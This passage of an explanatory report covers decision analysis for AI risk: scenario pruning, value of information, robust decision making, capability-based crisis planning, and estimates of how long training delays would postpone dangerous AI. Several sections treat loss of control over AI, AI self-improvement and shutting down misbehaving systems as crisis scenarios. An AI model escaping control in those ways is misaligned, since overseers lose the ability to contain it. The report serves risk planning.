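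One reason is that the early methods compare only the scenarios themselves, not what each would mean for the decision. *Scenario Reduction for Two-Stage Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs* (Werner, Morales and colleagues, 2026) compares them with methods that take the decision into account. One of these, which Bertsimas and Mundru proposed in 2023, considers how much worse off a planner would be if she prepared for one scenario and then faced the other. By that measure, job losses of 30% and 40% would be almost the same scenario if the ministry would launch the same emergency programme for both.

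Werner and colleagues tested the methods on the choice of which power stations to run in networks with 24 and 300 connection points. They measured how much more a plan based on the reduced set of scenarios would cost than the best plan for the full set. With about five scenarios, their new measure of distance kept the extra cost to roughly 2.1% in the small network and 0.4% in the large one. The usual measures often needed 25 scenarios or more to do as well. The researchers could calculate the extra cost only because they chose problems they could still solve in full, which people who need to reduce the set normally can't do.

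Nobody has equations that give the cost of every plan in every AI future, so the analyst has to judge which paths are similar. She can still add the probability of each path she cuts to a similar one she keeps. In the forty-path example, suppose that 25 of the small paths are enough like the 2% path that the same safeguards would work against them. She adds their 2.5% to it, making 4.5%. The other 15 all involve accidents in power grids and payment systems, so she merges them into one path with 1.5%. The tree now has two of these paths instead of 41, and the total risk is still 6%.

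### Rules for cutting

Four rules follow for trees of AI futures:

1. **Limit the share of expected harm that all the cuts remove together.** If the limit is 5% and the 41 paths in the example are equally harmful, the analyst may delete 0.3 points of the 6%, which is three of the small paths.
2. **Merge before deleting.** The other 37 small paths have to go into paths that resemble them. A path that resembles nothing else is usually worth keeping.
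3. **Add up the deleted paths and print the sum.** "5.7%, plus 0.3% in paths we deleted" tells a reader how much the cutting could matter.
4. **Keep a remainder branch for futures nobody listed, and explain how you chose its size.** It should be separate from the sum of the deletions, because the analyst can calculate that sum but has to guess the remainder.

An analyst can choose the remainder's size by checking an old list against later events. Suppose a list of AI dangers from two years ago covered 16 of the 20 serious incidents since then and missed a fifth. If the listed paths now add up to 6%, a remainder of 1.5% would make up a fifth of the new total, 7.5%. The incidents were presumably much smaller than a catastrophe, and a list may cover catastrophes less well, so the analyst could also show the totals with a remainder of 3% or 6%. The experiments on cars that would not start are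 a reason to take the larger figures seriously. If she publishes her reasoning, a reader who thinks the incidents are a poor guide can substitute another figure.

### Comparing safeguards and certifying safety

The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought models of selected scenarios were useful for finding the main routes to harm and comparing safeguards. They were more doubtful about using these models to set limits or certify that a system is safe, because those tasks need an upper bound or a worst case, and the models may give only a lower bound on the danger.

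The sum of the estimates for the listed paths is a reliable lower bound only if those estimates are not too high. The experts who gave ten paths 1% each, when 0.2% was right, got a total of 10% instead of 2%. Unlisted paths would have to add at least 8 points for 10% to be a lower bound. A regulator should therefore check the individual estimates before treating their sum as the minimum risk.

Leaving out branches can also distort comparisons between safeguards. Suppose the listed paths carry a 6% risk. A filter against one kind of attack would remove 3 percentage points of it, and a procedure for shutting down any misbehaving system would remove 2, so the filter looks better. Now suppose the unlisted paths carry another 3%. The filter does nothing about that risk, but the procedure prevents a third of it, as it does on the listed paths. Each safeguard then removes 3 points, and if the unlisted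 risk is any larger, the procedure is better. A partial model therefore tends to favour safeguards against specific dangers over general ones, because it omits much of the risk that the general ones reduce.

Certifying safety is much harder. Murray and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures preventing an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To show that an aircraft meets such a limit, an analyst has to show that the combined rate of the failures she listed and those she left out is below it. Murray and colleagues write that the chosen scenarios must represent a large enough part of the danger to support a decision on whether to release an AI model. But Jackson and colleagues report that there are no objective criteria for how much is enough. Coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, which has well-established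 lists of attack methods, and it is harder to judge for loss of control over AI, which has no past cases to compare.

An upper bound on a risk has to come from evidence that covers every route to the disaster, including routes nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues mention one example, the lack of biological attacks in recent years, which limits how high the risk can have been. If a type of disaster has not happened for 30 years, its yearly probability is unlikely to have been 10% or more, because the chance of 30 years without one would then have been at most about 4% (0.9³⁰). That bound is far too loose to justify cutting a branch, and it comes from years when attackers had much less help from AI.

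## Which branches could change a decision?

The cutoff that reduced a 6% risk to 2% in the forty-path example may do serious harm or none, depending on what someone would do at each figure. Suppose a disaster would cost a government $100 billion, and preparing for it would cost $2 billion and halve the loss. If the chance of the disaster is p, doing nothing costs 100p on average and preparing costs 2 + 50p, in billions of dollars, so preparing costs less when p is above 4%.

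| Chance of the disaster | Average cost of doing nothing | Average cost of preparing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2 billion | $3 billion | Do nothing |
| 4% | $4 billion | $4 billion | Either |
| 6% | $6 billion | $5 billion | Prepare |

The government prepares if it uses the full tree but does nothing if it uses the truncated one, which costs it $1 billion more on average. If the cutoff had shrunk a 20% risk to 10%, the error would have been larger, but the government would have prepared anyway.

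### When two paths count as one

For a given decision, an analyst can merge two paths when every option has the same consequences on both. Suppose a health ministry is deciding how much vaccine to stockpile against a virus designed with the help of AI. In one path terrorists release the virus, and in another it escapes from a laboratory. If a stockpile of any given size would save the same number of lives either way, the ministry can merge the paths. A police force deciding whether to hire more investigators needs to keep the paths separate.

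Paths can also differ in ways that no option affects. If a recession would cost the government $30 billion whether or not it prepares for the disaster, the recession adds $30 billion to the cost of both options and doesn't change which one is better.

Merging two paths that have the same best option can still change the decision. Suppose there is a 1% chance of the $100 billion disaster and a 10% chance of a smaller one that would cost $5 billion. A government that knew either was coming would pay $2 billion to halve the loss. Without that knowledge, preparing saves an average of only (0.01 × 50) + (0.10 × 2.5), or $0.75 billion, so it isn't worth $2 billion. If the analyst merges the two into an 11% chance of a $100 billion disaster, preparing seems to save $5.5 billion, and the government spends the $2 billion anyway.

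### What an answer is worth

A question is decision-relevant if its answer could change which option is best. Its value is the average cost of the government's best choice without the answer, minus the average cost when the government can choose after learning the answer.

At a 6% risk, the government prepares, at an average cost of $5 billion. Suppose it could first learn the answer to a question that is equally likely to raise the risk to 11% or lower it to 1%. At 11% it would prepare, at an average cost of $7.5 billion (2 + 5.5). At 1% it would not prepare, at an average cost of $1 billion. The average of the two is $4.25 billion, which is $0.75 billion less than the original $5 billion, so the answer is worth $0.75 billion. A question that would move the risk to 7% or 5% is worth nothing, because the government would prepare in both cases.

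The same method gives an upper limit on what a forecast of this disaster is worth. If the government could know for certain whether the disaster would happen, it would pay $52 billion 6% of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $3.12 billion. No forecast can therefore be worth more than $1.88 billion to it.

This measure can rank questions differently from the one McCaslin and colleagues used, which is how far we expect an answer to move a belief. The table compares two questions, both starting from a belief of 6%.

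| Question | Possible results | Share of uncertainty removed | Value to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare warning sign | 5% chance of rising to 25%, 95% chance of falling to 5% | 4.5% | $0 |
| An ordinary indicator | Equal chances of 9% and 3% | 3.7% | $0.25 billion |

A forecaster learns more from the warning sign, but the government would prepare whatever the result. The ordinary indicator can change the decision because it sometimes lowers the estimated risk below 4%, in which case the government does not prepare and saves the money.

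That ranking depends on the list of options. Suppose the government could also ban the technology, which would cost $10 billion and prevent the whole loss. A ban would be better than preparing if the risk were above 16%. The warning sign could then change the decision, and it would be worth about $0.23 billion, nearly as much as the indicator. So an analyst who draws the tree before anyone has listed the options may prune the wrong questions.

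Two questions can also change a decision together when neither could alone. Say one question would move the risk up or down by 1 percentage point and an unrelated one would move it by 1.5 points. Neither can lower the risk from 6% to below the 4% at which the government should act, but if both answers are reassuring, the risk falls to 3.5% and the government should do nothing. An analyst should test a few plausible pairs before she deletes both questions.

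A dispute about probability is likewise worth settling only if it could change a decision. The answers from the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument came to 0.2%, 1% or 2.4%, depending on the method. If a precaution is worth taking only when the probability is above 4%, a government that trusts those forecasters can skip it without deciding which method is right. If the precaution cost an eighth as much, it would be worth taking above 0.5%, and the decision would depend on the method.

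### Starting from the plan's weak point

A government can sometimes look for its threshold before estimating any probabilities. *Navigating the Unknown*, an article from Maven's Notebook (2023), quotes RAND researcher Robert Lempert on the example of a coastal structure. Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise over the coming decades, but engineers can work out with high confidence how much rise would make the structure useless.

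Robust decision making applies this idea to plans of all kinds. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps:

1. Structure the decision, by listing the goals, the options and the uncertainties.
2. Use a computer model to see how each plan performs in a large number of futures.
3. Search the results for the conditions in which a plan fails. This step is called scenario discovery.
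4. Compare ways of fixing the weakness, decide whether they are worth their cost, and go round again with the improved plan.

The aim is a plan that does reasonably well in many futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one. In a study of the Colorado River that Lempert (2016) summarises, analysts tested the current management plan and adaptive alternatives in 24,000 futures, scoring them on 26 measures, from water supply to recreation. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) had earlier applied the approach to water management in California.

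The labour ministry from the matrix example could do the same with its retraining plan. Suppose its analysts simulate 10,000 futures, varying the answers to the six questions about AI along with the share of office jobs lost, the speed of the losses and the number of manual jobs available. They count the plan as a failure if more than a million people wait over a year for a course, which happens in 1,800 of the futures.

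A common search algorithm starts with all 10,000 futures. It repeatedly cuts off a thin slice at one end of one variable's range, each time choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining futures. The analysts judge each resulting region by its density (the share of its futures in which the plan fails) and its coverage (the share of all failures that it contains).

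| Conditions | Futures | Failures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1,800 | 18% | 100% |
| More than 20% of office jobs disappear | 4,000 | 1,600 | 40% | 89% |
| and they disappear within three years | 1,600 | 1,440 | 90% | 80% |
| and few manual jobs are available | 1,050 | 1,008 | 96% | 56% |

The third row is probably the best choice, since its two conditions account for most of the failures. Together they describe a scenario worth discussing at the ministry, in which many office jobs disappear quickly. The algorithm's conditions don't include which company leads in AI, so for this decision the ministry can merge the branches that differ only in that respect.

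The ministry's matrix started from a meeting where staff rated the driving forces, but in scenario discovery the axes come last. Lempert (2020), citing work with Benjamin Bryant, writes that scenarios chosen by experts may be ambiguous, biased or unconnected to the decision, and that the experts may fail to pick the best small set. He wants scenarios to "emerge from analysis, not be assembled as inputs to it".

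The minister still has to consider probability, but only whether it exceeds a threshold. Suppose a reserve fund would cost $1 billion and save $8 billion if many jobs disappeared quickly, but save nothing otherwise. The fund is worth its cost if that scenario has a probability above 12.5%. She should not use the share of simulated futures, 16%, as her estimate, because that share depends on the ranges the analysts chose for each variable. It would have been higher if they had allowed for job losses of up to 60% instead of 40%.

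The method needs a model good enough to show how a plan fails. Water managers have had such models for decades, but nobody has a tested model of how an AI company's board, a parliament and a frightened public would behave in a crisis. A simulation also can't show a failure that its equations don't allow. Lempert (2025) argues in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the search for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems such as climate change. That seems right for AI too, but a large set of simulated futures from a poor model can give just as much false confidence as a poor forecast.

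### What a government must be able to do in a crisis

Without a simulation model, people can do the stress test by hand. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) adapted a defence-planning method for working out what a state must be able to do across many possible crises, instead of which crisis is most likely. They point out that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that spreads through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. They also note that the UK's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year.

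They chose four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class they picked three yes/no questions, which give eight combinations. For loss of control, the questions are whether access to the AI is concentrated rather than widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has been improving itself. They looked for a published scenario to fit each combination and, where several did, kept the most severe. They used this method, a form of morphological analysis, to avoid the imbalance of an older American list, in which 12 of 15 national planning scenarios were about terrorism. Their library has 28 or 29 scenarios; the paper gives both figures.

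Each capability is something a government can do to a particular target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. The researchers rate every capability in every scenario on five points:

- whether the scenario creates a need for it
- whether a competent government could improvise it in time
- whether the response would fail without it
- how well it works, from 1 to 3
- how much harm using it would do, from 1 to 3

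A decision rule then turns the ratings into a ranking. Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

| Rule | When a capability passes |
|---|---|
| No-regret | There is a need for it, it helps at least partly and it does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
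| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | It passes the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human existence |

Ministers who disagree about how cautious to be may still agree on what to build. In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under every rule except the decisive-only rule. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, and containing systems in use came first with 32%.

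The agreement between rules is weaker evidence than it seems. Four of the five rules count a capability that helps only partly, and the worst-case rule is the load-bearing rule applied to fewer scenarios, so the rankings were bound to be similar. The one rule that required a decisive effect produced a different order. A minister who wants to know what would stop a crisis might therefore start with containment.

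The pilot also found that some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities the researchers rated, with no substitute for any of them, so a government with 11 might do little better than one with none. Biological scenarios needed few of the capabilities. The researchers then compared how often a scenario called for a capability with how often a government could improvise it. The shortfall was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can do more of what is needed.

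Scenarios in the same class differed about as much as scenarios in different classes. If that holds up, "cyberattack" and "loss of control" are poor branches for this purpose, and an analyst should instead group scenarios that need the same capabilities.

The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and did the ratings themselves. They say they treat the ranking as tentative. A full set of ratings would cover 65 × 28, or 1,820, pairs of capability and scenario, with several raters for each. The method also counts each scenario once, which gives them all the same weight. As Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, the choice of scenarios then affects the ranking in the way probabilities would have. A planner who added ten more cyberattacks to the library would make every cyber defence look more important.

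### Acting now or waiting for a sign

Mengesha and colleagues identify what a government should be able to do but deliberately leave out when it should start paying for it. One answer is to set a trigger, an observable event that the government agrees in advance will make it act or reconsider. For example, Sarma and colleagues say governments should revise plans that assume slow progress if AI independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or if it automates more than half of AI research.

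A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. The government facing a 6% risk could wait for the answer that will move the risk to 11% or 1%. If preparing late worked just as well, waiting would cost $4.25 billion on average, compared with $5 billion for preparing now. But suppose late preparation prevents only a quarter of the loss instead of half. If the risk rises to 11%, the expected cost is 2 + (0.11 × 75), or $10.25 billion. If it falls to 1%, the expected cost is $1 billion. Waiting then costs $5.6 billion on average, so the government should prepare now. Waiting is better only if late preparation would prevent more than about 36% of the loss.

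Different policies therefore need to respond to different signs. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to what AI can demonstrably do, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. They would let support for displaced workers respond to measured job losses, provided that governments prepare the programs beforehand, because enhanced unemployment insurance and retraining places take years to arrange. They want spending on research and talent to continue whatever the timeline. Expertise in testing AI systems is useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, so a government can fund it without knowing when that will happen.

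They are wary of triggers that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about their significance once AI seems to have reached them. Mengesha and colleagues add that disagreement over whether AI has crossed a threshold can block action altogether. *Developing Key Indicators for Adaptive Water Planning* (Groves, Bloom and colleagues, 2015) addresses a version of this problem, how water agencies can choose indicators to guide changes to their plans. For AI, a sensible compromise is to fix the date and agenda of a review in advance and leave the response open. For example, a government could promise that its security committee will meet within two weeks of a given test result.

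### Six weeks that become three days

Sarma and colleagues complain that a 20% forecast is little help in deciding what to do, and recommend that forecasters estimate how the outcome would change under different choices. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar point about risk in general. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of AI as a throw of dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", arguing that the danger depends on what developers and governments do.

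The essay also announced a choice that forecasters could evaluate. Anthropic delayed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its models' security and alignment (how reliably they act as intended). No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage.

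A day later, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thought this slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues in the meantime.

Researchers have also estimated the effects of alternatives. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates how long such a wait would delay superintelligence (ASI). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also from the AI Futures Project, proposes capping the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more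 capable.

| Choice | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one training run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | AI that can do nearly all office work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| The same | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
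| Cap such research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

How useful the table is depends on how much time is needed. Gould and Bostock quote an earlier essay in which Amodei argued that an extra year or two before the critical point could greatly reduce the risk. Only the cap on computing power comes close to that, and the choice would be the same if the 126 days were really 90 or 150. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which none of these measures would provide without an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The disagreement that matters for policy is over how much time is needed and which options are realistic, so more precise estimates of each delay would not settle it.

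A tree for a government that needs months to change its emergency plans can omit whether Anthropic starts training in November or January, because the plans would be the same either way. A security agency worried about the theft of Anthropic's models might keep that branch, because the company is using the time to protect them. The figure of 2 to 3 days also doesn't include any effect on other companies, and Amodei says Anthropic's strategy relies on others copying its safer practices.

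The estimates are medians of wide ranges, and the project's forecast dates have moved both earlier and later. But the difference between the dates forecast under two choices may be more reliable than either date. If the model puts superintelligence a year too early, it will probably do so with and without a waiting period, so much of the error cancels out. Errors in the part of the model that the choice affects don't cancel. If new models speed up research much more than Lifland assumes, holding them back for 60 days would have a larger effect. Gould and Bostock used the same model, so their figures add little independent support.

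### Belief and plausibility

A critic could accept all of this and object that the 6% in the first example has hardly any evidence behind it. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability hides the difference between randomness and ignorance. Imagine a die on which you have seen three of the six sides. One has a star and two are blank. Lohn distinguishes three answers to a question about stars:

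- Belief is the strength of the evidence for a star. Only one side certainly has one, so it is 1/6, or 17%.
- Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against. Two sides certainly have no star, so it is 4/6, or 67%.
- Probability, judging from the sides you have seen, is 1/3, or 33%.

An expert on AI risk could give three numbers that add up to one: her certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), her certainty that it won't (N), and her ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates probability as C ÷ (C + N). An expert who gives a probability of 25% might mean C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance, or C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and almost total ignorance. Plausibility is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

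Lohn applies this to the sceptics and the worried experts in the adversarial collaboration, whose estimates of the probability of catastrophe were 0.1% and 25%. Both groups could have had the same belief, 0.05%, if the sceptics thought they had good evidence against a catastrophe and the worried experts thought hardly anyone knew anything. They would then disagree about how reassuring the evidence is, which people could investigate. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the two groups these questions. Their written arguments suggest that their beliefs differed as well.

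Combining several experts' answers can give very different results, depending on how their uncertainty is interpreted and which rule is used. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the rest of each answer reflects ignorance, the usual rules for combining independent experts give a belief of 32%. If it reflects certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. Lohn acknowledges that the rules sometimes produce paradoxical results, and that experts have had more practice with probabilities and may be less accurate with belief and plausibility.

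The formula for probability is also less reliable than the die example suggests. It assumes that the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen, but evidence about today's AI may be a poor sample of what a much more capable system would do. And an expert with very little evidence, such as the one with 0.001 and 0.003, still gets a confident-looking 25%.

A decision-maker who gives up single probabilities may be unable to choose between options. Suppose an adviser says that belief in the $100 billion disaster is 1%, its plausibility is 60%, and the true probability lies between them. (Lohn warns that the two numbers are not always bounds on a probability, particularly when experts conflict.) Preparing would then save between $0.5 billion and $30 billion, before counting its $2 billion cost. If flood defences at the same price would save $3 billion, the government can't tell which to buy.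 It also can't calculate how much answering a question would be worth, or check afterwards whether the adviser was well calibrated.

Rules that seem to avoid choosing a probability often imply one anyway. One popular rule is to choose the option you would regret least in the worst case. If the risk turns out to be 1%, a government that prepared has spent $1.5 billion too much. If it turns out to be 60%, a government that did nothing has suffered $28 billion in avoidable losses, so under this rule the government prepares. In this example, the rule recommends preparing whenever the midpoint between the lowest and highest risk is above 4%, which is the same as using that midpoint, here 30.5%, as the probability. There is so little evidence against most imaginable AI catastrophes that their plausibility will be close to 100%, and the rule would favour preparing for nearly all of them.

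The range is most useful when it lies entirely on one side of the threshold, here 4%. If belief were 5%, the government could prepare without arguing about whether the risk was 5% or 60%. If plausibility were 3%, it could spend the money elsewhere. When the threshold falls within the range, someone has to judge at least whether the risk is above or below 4%.

Lohn advises officials to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. In the example, if an adviser's 6% estimate comes from plenty of evidence on both sides, it is unlikely to change much, and the government can simply prepare. If the estimate comes mostly from ignorance, new evidence could easily bring it below 4%, so the government has more reason to pay for research and to start with preparations it can cancel.
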